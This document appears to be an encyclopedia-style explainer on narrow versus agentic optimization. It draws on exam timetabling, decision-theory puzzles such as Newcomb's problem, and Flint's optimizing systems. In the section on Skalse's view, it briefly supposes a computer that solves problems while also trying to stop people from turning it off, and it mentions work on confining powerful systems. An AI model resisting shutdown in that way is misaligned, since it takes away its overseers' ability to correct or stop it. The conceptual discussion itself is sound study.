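# Narrow and agentic optimization

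## What narrow and agentic optimization mean

An optimizer is a system that searches through options for one that does well by some standard. Examples include a program that schedules exams so that no student has two at once, and a commuter comparing routes to work. Some writers on artificial intelligence and decision theory (the study of rational choice) sort optimizers into two kinds by what the standard is about. A *narrow optimizer* ranks options by their own features, apart from any effect they have. An *agentic optimizer* ranks options by their outcomes in a world that includes the optimizer itself, so it has to take its own way of choosing into account. These terms are unsettled, and one reply in the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* describes what an agent is and what an optimizer is as open research problems.

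### The parts of an optimization problem

Most optimization, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe it, is some variant of one pattern. There is a space of candidates, there is a function that gives each candidate a score, and the task is to pick a candidate with a high score. In symbols, the task is to find

$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; f(a),$$

the member $a$ of the set $A$ for which $f(a)$ is largest. The scoring function expresses the *criterion*, the standard by which the optimizer ranks its candidates. A working optimizer also needs a search procedure, because the set is usually far too big to go through one by one.

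Exam timetabling has all of these parts in plain sight. Ceschia, Di Gaspero and Schaerf (2022), in *Educational Timetabling*, set out the simplest standard version, which Carter and colleagues proposed in 1996. The input is a table of which students take which exams, and a candidate assigns every exam to a period. One constraint is hard, so any candidate that breaks it is out: two exams with a student in common cannot share a period. The rest of the criterion is a penalty for crowding. If $k$ students take both of two exams, placing those exams one period apart costs $16k$, two periods apart $8k$, and so on down to $k$ at five periods, with no cost beyond that. Writing $t_i$ for the period of exam $i$ and $k_{ij}$ for the number of students who take both $i$ and $j$, the total cost is

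$$C(t) = \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ 1 \le |t_i - t_j| \le 5}} k_{ij}\, 2^{\,5-|t_i-t_j|},$$

and the lowest total wins. Two exams with thirty students in common cost 480 if they are back to back and 30 if they are five periods apart.

Only the enrolment table and the timetable go into $C$. Someone who had both could compute the score without knowing where the university is or whether anyone will use the timetable.

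The search is the hard part. One of the thirteen benchmark cases has 81 exams and 18 periods, which allows $18^{81}$ assignments (a 102-digit number) before the clash rule removes any. According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), educational timetabling is in general NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the cases grow. As far as Ceschia and colleagues knew in January 2022, nobody had proved a timetable to be the best possible for any of the thirteen cases.

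Some writers reserve the word "optimizer" for things that do this searching themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) requires an internal search guided by an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but its designer did the searching, so by this standard the optimizer is the designer, not the cap.

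### One schedule, two criteria

Suppose a teacher has to schedule a class's lessons for the week. She lists the subjects, rooms and time slots and looks for an arrangement in which nobody has to be in two places at once and mathematics is not always in the last hour of the day. She can compare two drafts just by looking at them, so she could do the same job for a school that did not exist.

Now suppose she instead judges each draft by what would happen at the school after she posted it. An early start on Monday might make half the class late, and moving the music lesson might cause the choir to disband. To compare drafts this way, she needs a *world model*, a representation of her surroundings that she can use to predict the effects of her actions.

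Her world model also has to include her. Suppose her colleagues have learned that she gives way to whoever complains first. Then even if a schedule looks settled, they will line up outside her office to complain, she will change it, and next year everyone will ask for more than they need. The outcome of a draft depends partly on how she draws up and revises drafts, so she cannot predict it without some description of how she decides. The definitions below call such a description inside the world model a *copy*.

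Boston's public schools learned in 2017 how much the two criteria can differ. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the case in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote an algorithm that set bus routes and school start times to cut costs, let high schools start later and distribute the good start times fairly. It did well by those standards. About 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing schedule, white students were the only group with a plurality (39 percent) starting in that window.

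The new schedule also moved 84 percent of start times, some from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, and the district dropped the plan the same month it came out. The superintendent wrote to families that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

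Boston did not necessarily need an agentic optimizer. Goodman suggests a smaller fix, running the program again with more weight on stability. A program that penalized every changed start time would still be narrow, because the penalty depends only on the old and new start times. People would have foreseen the parents' reaction and turned it into a penalty the program could compute. An agentic optimizer would have had to predict that reaction itself, including the reaction to its own role in making the schedule. Some of the parents' signs read "Families over algorithms", and Goodman thinks the algorithmic process became a scapegoat. If so, the outcome depended on what produced the schedule as well as on the start times.

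### The two definitions

The definitions come from an exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much writing on AI safety appears. The exchange began with a question about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers want. On 23 January 2025, Donald Hobson asked readers to imagine that aliens with values very unlike ours are about to switch on a superintelligence that is friendly to them, and that humans can see all the aliens' source code and research notes. He asked how much this would help us solve our own version of the alignment problem.

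The discussion turned to whether a language model could do useful alignment research while playing the part of a researcher. Hobson hoped it could, because such a character might be at least as limited in its optimizing as a human is. Hobson considered "domain limited" optimization natural. The prototypical example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which applies a great deal of optimization to a very small domain. A teacher does something similar when arranging the class schedule without considering whether to put nanobots in the students' brains.

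A reply agreed and tried to make the idea exact. It treats an optimizer as a function, a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The teacher's function targets "criteria about the isolated function's own output". Its input is a simple data structure whose units stand for schedule-related things, whereas an agent's question would draw on her entire world model. The teacher then reads the output as a possible schedule. An agent is itself the function, and its target is "the outcome of a system containing a copy of this function". The reply adds that the teacher is an idealized case and that real brains may not be so neat.

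The copy enters because of a puzzle about reference. How can a mathematical function be about the world at all? Mathematics comes with no ready-made object called "the world". Someone who wants a criterion about the world has to build a structure that mirrors it and let the criterion refer to that structure. A faithful mirror of a world with the agent in it has the agent in it too. The real agent and the mirrored one then compute the same function, so whatever the one decides, the other decides. Nearly all functions have no such structure in them, as the reply points out, which makes the agentic criterion a special construction and the narrow one the ordinary case. (That is a point about functions in general. Which kind a training process tends to produce is a separate matter.)

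Decision theorists had already arrived at something close to the agentic criterion. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They offer this as a rule for choosing well, whereas the LessWrong reply uses nearly the same words to define an agent.

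A world model alone does not make a criterion agentic. Demski and Garrabrant describe Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and predict what his actions will lead to, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is an *embedded agent*, which means she is part of the world she acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same material. She cannot store a full model of it, so she can only reason about a rough copy of herself.

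Emmy's case is clearly agentic. Alexei's is harder to classify because the definitions don't cover someone who predicts effects in a world that doesn't include him. The most natural reading is that he is optimizing narrowly and the rules of the game are part of the criterion. The same reading applies to Deep Blue, which ranks a move by the positions that could follow. The rules of chess determine those positions, and the positions don't include the machine.

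The reply also warns that "domain limited" and "agentic" are not fundamental types. It suggests that the more basic fact is that some complex problems have subproblems that one can, or must, isolate. On this understanding, the labels apply to problems as someone has posed them rather than to the person working on them, who may work on both kinds in one afternoon. The teacher may be weighing what her schedule will do to the school and stop for ten minutes to work out which rooms are free on Thursday. Finding the free rooms is then a *domain-limited subproblem*, with its own small input and a criterion that applies only to the answer.

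### Strength, bodies and minds

A narrow optimizer can be very powerful. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. In a later comment, Hobson imagines a much more powerful example, an incredibly fast solver for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. One can write the requirement "this string is a proof that the proof checker accepts" as such a list, up to some maximum length of proof, and any solution then gives a proof. So the solver, together with a proof checker, could prove more or less any provable statement. With a fluid dynamics simulator in place of the checker, it could design efficient aerofoils. Its criterion in both cases would still be whether the values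 it returns satisfy the list.

The word "agentic" misleads in the other direction, by suggesting a robot or something with experiences. Demski and Garrabrant write an agent and its universe as two short programs, about a dozen lines in all. The universe program pays $10 if the agent outputs 10 and $5 if it outputs 5. The agent program searches for proofs about which payout would follow from which output, then returns one of the two numbers. It has no body, and nobody would suspect such a short program of being conscious. But the universe program refers to the agent program, so the agent is reasoning about the outcome of a system that contains a copy of itself, which is all the definition requires.

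A system needs even less to steer its surroundings. *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) gives the example of a simple learning program that keeps a table of numbers and adjusts them by trial and reward. The program learns to push its environment in a particular direction without running any internal search.

### Four views of the difference

Skalse argues that the two kinds are different because their criteria are about different things, so a system can be an excellent optimizer of one kind without being the other at all. An opposing view is that every optimizer acts on the world because it runs on physical hardware, and that the narrow kind is only a convenient way of describing a machine while ignoring the rest of what it does. A third view is that narrow optimizers become agentic as they get stronger, since a powerful enough search for an answer may find plans that involve changing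 the outside world. The fourth view, from the LessWrong reply, is that agents cannot consist of agentic functions at every level, so they must be built partly from narrow optimizers.

Some of these views are compatible. The LessWrong reply combines the first and the fourth, distinguishing the two kinds of optimization by their criteria and then arguing that the agentic kind needs the narrow kind inside it. Even the claim that one kind turns into the other depends on a difference between them. The views differ on whether self-reference forces a regress that only narrow subproblems can end, what an optimizer saves and loses by splitting a problem into such subproblems, and how anyone could tell which kind of optimizer a real system is.

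## The view that the two differ in what they are judged on

Skalse's post *Two senses of “optimizer”* makes the plainest case that narrow and agentic optimizers differ in kind. In one sense, an optimizer is a system that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a computer running gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that engineers use to train neural networks. In the other sense, it is a system that reliably pushes its environment in some direction, as people do.

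A system can solve problems well without steering its environment. Suppose someone connects a solver for linear programs (problems of maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums) to the controls of a simulated environment, so that every solution becomes an action. Unless the connection is unusually clever, there is no reason to expect the solutions to push the environment in any particular direction, and better solutions wouldn't help. Conversely, a simple reward learner steers without any internal search.

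A commenter below the post argues that no amount of computing power would close the gap. An arbitrarily large computer running a brute-force search on a formal problem would generate each candidate, score it, and keep it if it beat the best so far. For the exam benchmark, it would repeat these steps for all $18^{81}$ assignments. A faster computer would finish sooner, but none of the steps would depend on what the timetable does to the university. The commenter later added that, for some problems, scoring a candidate may itself set off an optimizer of the steering kind, as when a search for the best trading program scores candidates by letting them trade. So the claim is safe only where checking a candidate is a self-contained calculation, as counting clashes is.

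Skalse answers the objection that a solver is itself a physical process by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The second computer differs from the first because it selects its behaviour partly for its effect on whether the machine stays on. It isn't just a stronger version of the first, which may well be the better solver.

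Skalse's steering sense is about what a system does, whereas an agentic criterion is about how a system ranks its options, so a system can meet one without the other. The reward learner steers, but it doesn't compare its outputs by how a modelled world would turn out. Another commenter imagines the opposite case, in which someone encodes the dynamics of the world as a list of logical conditions and asks an extremely powerful solver, like the one Hobson imagined, for actions that would achieve a goal. The solver's machinery is ordinary, but its criterion is now about the world. When someone asked whether this would still be an optimizer in the steering sense if it found the plan and didn't execute it, the commenter leaned towards no. The agentic criterion is the same either way, so one advantage of using it is that we can apply it by looking at the problem, without knowing how the answer will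 be used.

### One school, two answers

A narrow optimizer takes an input $x$ and returns

$$N(x) = \underset{y \in Y}{\arg\max}\; C(x, y),$$

where $Y$ is the set of possible outputs and $C$ is the criterion. Everything that $C$ needs is in the pair $(x, y)$. For a teacher drawing up a class schedule, $x$ might be a list of subjects, rooms and staff, and $C$ might be minus the number of clashes.

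Suppose her search has narrowed to two drafts. Timetable A has no clashes but moves Friday sport, while timetable B has one clash and leaves sport where it is. The head of the school won't allow Friday sport to be moved, so if she receives A, the head will reject it and keep last year's timetable, which has four clashes.

| Draft | Clashes on paper | What the head does | Clashes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
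| A | 0 | rejects it, keeps last year's | 4 |
| B | 1 | accepts it | 1 |

The narrow function returns A, because it ranks the drafts by the clashes on paper. An agentic optimizer ranks them by the clashes in use and returns B. As a program, its criterion looks like this:

```
def world():
    draft = agent()
    if moves_friday_sport(draft):
        return -clashes(last_year)
    return -clashes(draft)
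```

Here `agent()` is the program that chooses the timetable. The program `world()` runs `agent()`, applies the head's rule and returns a score of −4 if `agent()` returns A or −1 if it returns B.

More computing power would not make the two optimizers give the same answer. A perfect narrow search would still return A, perhaps with a proof that no timetable has fewer clashes. Both answers are correct, because one question asks which draft has the fewest clashes and the other asks which draft leaves the school with the fewest. A teacher who sent in A would have made her mistake when she chose which question to ask.

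### A world with no inputs

The program `world()` takes no input, so once the code of `agent()` is fixed, `world()` can return only one number. This is a problem because the usual way to optimize is to give a function different inputs and compare the results. Demski and Garrabrant point out that their embedded agent, Emmy, has no such function, because the action she will take is another fact about her environment.

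Programs of this sort come from discussions of decision theory on LessWrong. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed viewing the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. The agent finds where the program calls it and works out how the rest of the program would run for each output it might give. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave a version, using Newcomb's problem, that is small enough to check by hand.

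*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly accurate predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. But agents who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

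Slepnev makes the predictor perfect by having it run the agent's own program. With 1 standing for the opaque box alone and 2 for both boxes, the world is:

```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + 1000
    return opaque
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent has the source code of both programs.

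1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "`agent()` = *a* implies `world()` = *u*".
2. Assuming that `agent()` = 1, it finds that the opaque box contains the million and that `world()` returns 1,000,000. It doesn't have to look at its own code to prove this.
3. Assuming that `agent()` = 2, it finds that the opaque box is empty and that `world()` returns 1,000.
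4. When the search ends, it takes the statement with the largest *u* and returns the *a* that goes with it, which is 1.

So the agent takes one box, and `world()` returns 1,000,000.

The third step is odd because the agent in fact returns 1, so the assumption that it returns 2 is false, and in logic a false assumption implies anything. The statement "`agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 5,000,000" is therefore true. If the agent proved it, the agent would take both boxes to get five million dollars that don't exist.

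A commenter under Slepnev's post explains why this can't happen, as long as the agent's axioms are consistent and the length limit leaves room for a few extra steps. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for the action it takes, its axioms would contradict each other. If it could prove two different payoffs for the action it doesn't take, it could also prove that taking that action leads to a contradiction. It could then prove any payoff for that action, including one higher than all the others, and its rule would make it take the action after all. So each action has only one provable payoff, and the easy proofs have already established both payoffs.

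The agent can't go through this reasoning itself, because it would need a proof that its own axioms are consistent, which it doesn't have. Lacking that proof protects it. The discussion under *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, a later post in the same line of work, describes an agent that learns too early that it will take action 2. It could then prove a huge payoff for action 1, switch to action 1 because of the proof, and so contradict what it had learned. The details of the search matter, since a slightly different proof-searcher ends up with the smaller sum in the five-and-ten problem.

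### A copy under another name

An agent facing `world()` could choose its output without finding proofs. It could replace both calls to `agent()` with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and return whichever number gave the better result. Commenters raised this with Slepnev, who conceded that the proof search doesn't add much for such simple worlds.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one line and the shortcut fails. The predictor now runs `agent2()`, a differently written program that always gives the same output as `agent()`:

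```
def world2():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 2:
        return opaque + 1000
    return opaque
```

Suppose the agent looks only for its own name and treats everything else as fixed. It reasons about the prediction as if it were a fact that the choice has nothing to do with:

| | If `agent2()` returns 1 | If `agent2()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
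| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either column, so the agent returns 2. But `agent2()` then returns 2 as well, and the agent gets $1,000. The top-right and bottom-left results in the table can never happen. An agent that can prove the two programs equivalent derives the same two theorems as before and gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the agent that overlooks the renamed copy.

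This is normal for anything that other people predict, since a predictor's model of someone isn't labeled. Dai had already drawn the distinction in general terms. An output of the subroutine S has *computational consequences* in every program that calls S, and *logical consequences* in programs that never mention S but call something equivalent to it, or something that always matches part of its output.

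Nesov's third variant is the most instructive because the problem looks ordinary. The world becomes `world3(action)`, which takes the agent's choice as an argument, while `agent2()` still makes the prediction inside. An agent that assumes its choice matters only through that argument will vary `action`, hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes. Nesov recommends substituting the agent's program back in for the argument, forgetting where it was substituted, and working out from scratch how the outcome depends on the decision. The agent then has to discover where in the world its decision makes a difference.

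Slepnev's method works only for worlds in which nothing about the agent matters except its output. If `world()` could read the agent's source code or measure how long it took to run, it could give any particular agent a low score, so no agent would do well in every world.

### Why mathematics supplies no world

The LessWrong reply that defined the two kinds of optimizer bases the distinction on the point that mathematics has no ready-made object called "the world". The clash-counting function, for example, works the same way on enrolments from a real school and on invented ones. To turn it into a criterion about a particular school, someone has to add things such as a rule for what the head accepts and a record of last year's timetable. These additions are only more rules and tables, and they are about the school because someone built them to match it.

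A complete match would have to include the timetabling program too, since it runs on a computer in the school office.

The argument explains very well why a solver can be strong without caring about its surroundings, since caring would take a large extra structure that nobody has put in. Its demand for completeness is weaker. No model of a school is complete, and a modeller may leave out the timetabling program for the same reason that she leaves out the plumbing. The omission does harm only if something else in the school depends on how the program selects a timetable.

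Building the structure is also much harder than it looks from the short programs. Dai treats translating preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program as a major open problem. The school's `world()` fits in five lines only because what the head will do is assumed in the example.

### Four things a criterion can be about

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) divides criteria more finely. It assumes a Cartesian boundary, a clean line between an agent and everything else. Actions cross the line outwards and observations cross it inwards. Environment states are outside the line, and the agent's internal states, such as its memories, are inside. Four functions connect these. *Observe* turns an environment state into an observation, *orient* updates the internal state, *decide* turns an internal state into an action, and *execute* gives the next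 environment state.

An agent's criterion, which Xu and Hubinger call its utility function, can be about any of the four kinds of thing or about several together. If $c_t = (e, i, a, o)$ records the environment state, internal state, action and observation at step $t$, and $T$ is the set of kinds that the agent values, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U_T(c_t|_T,\, t)\right],$$

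where $c_t|_T$ keeps only the entries of $c_t$ that belong to $T$. Each row of the table pairs one of their examples with a way to judge a school timetable.

| Criterion about | Example | A timetable is good if |
|---|---|---|
| actions | a bot that just wants to twitch | the document has few clashes |
| observations | a bot that wants a perfect virtual reality | few complaints reach the teacher |
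| environment states | a maximizer of the number of paperclips | few pupils at the school have clashes |
| internal states | a bot that cares only about being happy | the teacher feels satisfied with it |

A teacher who judged her work by the complaints she received could do very well by closing her email account. That wouldn't work if she judged it by the state of the school, although she might still close the account so that she could get more done.

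The narrow function $N(x)$ fits this scheme. Xu and Hubinger point out that a question-answering system's utility function ranks answers differently depending on the question, so it is defined over internal states and actions together. A timetabling program's utility function is defined the same way, with $x$ in the program's memory and $y$ as its action.

An agentic criterion is harder to place. It is about environment states, but that isn't enough, because the basic Cartesian world model leaves the agent out. It consists of seven parts: the four sets of things and the functions *observe*, *orient* and *execute*. Xu and Hubinger add *decide* as an eighth part to get a model that includes the agent's own rule, and they consider an agent that picks the whole rule at once:

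$$\text{decide}^* = \underset{\text{decide} \,\in\, A^I}{\arg\max}\; U(M + \text{decide}),$$

where $M$ is the seven-part model and $A^I$ is the set of all rules from internal states to actions. Even this doesn't handle `agent2()`. Changing *decide* in the model changes the agent and whatever the agent causes, but a predictor's copy elsewhere stays as it was. They describe the construction of a model in which the copy changes too as an open problem.

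The outcomes used to judge a choice can also be more or less distant from it. Xu and Hubinger quote a chess example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. A player may prefer a move because castling looks good, because it saves a bishop, because it wins the game, because people will then respect his research team, or because all this adds up to a fulfilling life. At each distance, the outcome may depend only on the move or also on how the player chose it.

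### Whether an agent needs a copy of itself

The head who protects Friday sport reacts only to the draft in front of her, so the school's `world` can have a slot for the draft after all. Putting in A and B gives −4 and −1. This makes the head's rule part of $x$ and turns the agentic criterion back into a narrow one, with a different $C$ that is about effects. A causal model that predicts an output's effects is enough for this, without any copy of the optimizer.

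*General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. The model recovered from the agent's behaviour predicts the next state from the current state and action, but it does not describe how the agent chooses its actions.

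AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter devised, has the same gap. It considers every computable environment, weights an environment program of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains that AIXI's environment may respond to its decisions but not to its policy, the rule that produces them. Nothing in such an environment can exploit a prediction of what AIXI will do. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it could not appear in any of the environments it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter try to prove that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent in the ways people commonly claim. They work mainly with a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

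A causal model fails if the school example is changed slightly, so that the head accepts any draft but plans a week ahead. She forecasts the draft by running a program equivalent to the teacher's on the same data. If she expects sport to move, she sets aside a spare classroom as a changing room, and losing that classroom adds three clashes to either timetable.

| | Head expects A | Head expects B |
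|---|---|---|
| Teacher's program returns A | 3 clashes | 0 clashes |
| Teacher's program returns B | 4 clashes | 1 clash |

Sending in the draft does not affect the forecast that the head made last week. A causal model therefore holds the forecast fixed, and A ranks higher because it has one clash fewer in each column. The head will have foreseen the choice of A, so the school gets three clashes. If the model instead treats the forecast and the draft as coming from the same function, B ranks higher and the school gets one clash.

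Decision theorists usually argue about this using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by setting it independently of its causes and tracing the effects forward. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected value of $2p$ and defecting has an expected value of $2p + 1$. Defecting has the higher expected value for every $p$, so both programs defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

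Soares and Fallenstein consider it a mistake to defect against a perfect copy of oneself. They acknowledge that many decision theorists hold that defecting is rational even then, because neither program's choice affects the other's. If that is right, an agent needs no copy of itself to choose well, and the low payoff is just the result of meeting a defector. Whether the copy is essential to agentic optimization therefore depends partly on a dispute about what rational choice is. The best argument for Soares and Fallenstein's view is that an agent following causal decision theory would choose to stop following it here. If the agent can rewrite itself before anyone copies it, it will turn itself into a cooperator, because its choice at that point does affect both programs.

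The same reasoning can hold when the other player is an imperfect copy of the agent. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice 90 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating is then worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and defecting is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more whenever the choices match more than 75 percent of the time. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's break-even accuracy is only 50.05 percent.

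Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory around this looser kind of resemblance. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings, and predict their own actions and observations. Two agents may resemble each other because they started from the same AI model or found similar solutions to similar tasks. An agent that has learned of the resemblance treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will choose, so it cooperates without having seen the other's code.

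However, evidence can be too loose a substitute for a copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a stock-trading program that estimates a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program and knows whether there is a scandal, asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The request explains this rule. Once the program has received it, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. A program that goes by the evidence would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays.

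But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program whose policy is to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, since the researcher will write to it whenever there isn't a scandal. A program whose policy is to refuse loses $0.6 million, the average cost of the scandal itself. To get this right, the program has to model the researcher's prediction as dependent on its policy and the scandal as independent of it.

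The formal method that Soares and Fallenstein examine for doing this is related to Slepnev's proof search. It looks for proofs of what would follow from each policy, so nobody has to tell it where the copies are. Any proof that a policy leads to a good outcome must account for the copies and variants that matter. But the method requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists, which no computer could do in general, and it has no proof to use when chance decides the outcome or its axioms are too weak to supply one.

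## The view that every optimizer acts on the world

A timetabling program always runs on a physical machine, which uses electricity, warms the room and sometimes breaks. Some of Skalse's critics conclude from this that a narrow optimizer is an ordinary physical process whose builders have kept its effects small.

### A solver is also a machine

The longest objection under *Two senses of “optimizer”* describes a solver for logical conditions in two ways. On paper, the solver has a set of variables $V$, a list of conditions $P$ and an algorithm $A$. A computer $C$ contains only their physical counterparts $C(V)$, $C(P)$ and $C(A)$, such as patterns of charge in memory chips. The algorithm $A$ is an abstraction, so $C(A)$ does all the work. People say that the computer "runs $A$" because they can match its physical steps to the steps of $A$. Because $C(A)$ physically rearranges the matter it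 touches, the commenter counts it as an optimizer of its environment.

If this is right, isolation has to be engineered, and it can fail. The machine may stop matching the algorithm, or it may match the algorithm and also do something else. For example, a computer could return the right answer to every problem and still set fire to the desk. The commenter thinks much of AI safety, mostly the work on confining powerful systems, deals with such failures.

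Skalse replied that one can view any solver this way, but that it is unclear how much this tells us, and that whether a particular solver leaks has to be examined case by case. The critic answered that every solver leaks a little, so the only question is how much. Someone else wanted a short way to say that the matter in a box carries out a certain computation and does nothing else of interest, and added that this wouldn't make the box safe. The critic accepted that usage, as long as nobody uses the label as a reason to ignore the machine.

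Another commenter asked how the objection applies to a program that searches a map for the shortest round trip through its cities by changing the route a little at a time. The critic said that all feedback is about the real world, since all computation happens there. The commenter agreed that running the program changes the world, but argued that an optimizer in the steering sense has to systematically bring about a certain state of its environment.

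Another comment gives the example of a computer wired so that starting any optimizer blows a fuse. Every optimizer run on that computer would change its environment. But a program looking for the shortest route would blow the same fuse as one looking for the longest, so the effect has nothing to do with what either program is searching for.

The commenter who gave the route-finder example also suggested, as a safeguard, taking a program's feedback only from inside the computer, so that only states of the computer get optimized. This condition is too weak, because Skalse's example of a computer that resists being turned off is also optimizing a state of the computer. The feedback has to measure the quality of the answer and not the machine's own condition.

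Other commenters tried to distinguish narrow from agentic optimization by what the optimizer knows about its environment, or by whether it cares about that environment. Knowledge can't be enough, since a world model alone doesn't make a criterion agentic. Caring is closer to the idea of a criterion, although the person who suggested it wasn't satisfied with either version.

### Flint's optimizing systems

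Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) turns the physical view into a definition. An *optimizing system* is a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of arrangements into a much smaller set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The large set is its *basin of attraction* and the small one is its *target configuration set*. A ball in a valley is a simple example because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way down.

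Flint's main computing example finds the square root of two. It minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2 = 2$, by repeatedly taking a small step down the slope. In outline, the program is:

```
x = 1.0
while True:
    slope = 4 * x * (x**2 - 2)
    if abs(slope) < 0.00000001:
        break
    x = x - 0.001 * slope
```

At $x = 1$ the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise slowly towards 1.41421356. If someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites $x$ with 10, the slope there is 3,920, so the next two estimates are 6.08 and about 5.23, and the program still ends up at the same answer. Most software can't recover from such a change. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using to answer a request will probably crash the server or produce a wrong page.

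This code's basin is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every value that the variable can hold. Overwriting $x$ with any value from 0.01 to 15 leads back to the right answer. If someone enters −1, the program finds −1.41421356, whose square is also 2. If they enter 0, the slope is zero and the program stops. If they enter 100, the next estimate is about −3,899 and the estimates grow without limit. These failures fit Flint's general point that every basin has an edge.

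In the other main example, Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders put them back the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Scrambling everything in the chamber, including the builders, would take the system out of its basin.

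Billiard balls in motion do not meet the definition because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not meet it either, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it does not return to the old one.

Flint insists on looking at the whole physical system. For a computer running gradient descent, the possible states are the arrangements of its atoms, and the target states are those in which certain memory cells contain the right answer. This makes the objection to Skalse more precise. Even the square-root program reliably steers some matter towards a target, but only a few memory cells.

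Physics also supports the claim that solvers always have side effects on the world. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), points out that the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of the universe can't become the same state. An optimizer can therefore reduce entropy only in part of the world. Entropy here measures how uncertain we are about which state something is in. The optimizer can reduce it by releasing heat into its surroundings, storing a record of the earlier state in its own memory, or using information it already shares with the part it is ordering. The square-root program turns many possible values of $x$ into one, so the information about which value it started with has to survive somewhere, most likely in the heat from the processor. That heat affects the world, but it plays no part in how the program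 selects an estimate.

Some narrow optimizers are not optimizing systems in Flint's sense, because they don't recover from disturbances the way the square-root program does. A brute-force search for a timetable keeps a record of the best one found so far. If someone replaces that record with a bad timetable after the search has passed the best one, the search will never return to the best one. A program that minimizes $x^2 - 6x$ by algebra solves $2x = 6$ and stops, so it has no later step that could correct a disturbance.

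### Where a solver and an agent fall on Flint's measures

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly it divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it just as effective. The entries for the program and the builders in this table are inferences from Flint's definitions.

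| System | Recovers from | Separate optimizer and object? | Easy to retarget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | loss of branches, even of its trunk | no | no, its genes would have to change in every cell |
| Square-root program | new values of one variable | yes, the code and the estimate | yes, change one constant |
| Robot moving a vase | many changes to the vase and the room | yes, the robot and the vase | yes, change a few memory cells |
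| House builders | missing walls, moved materials | mostly, the builders and the house | fairly, change the blueprint |

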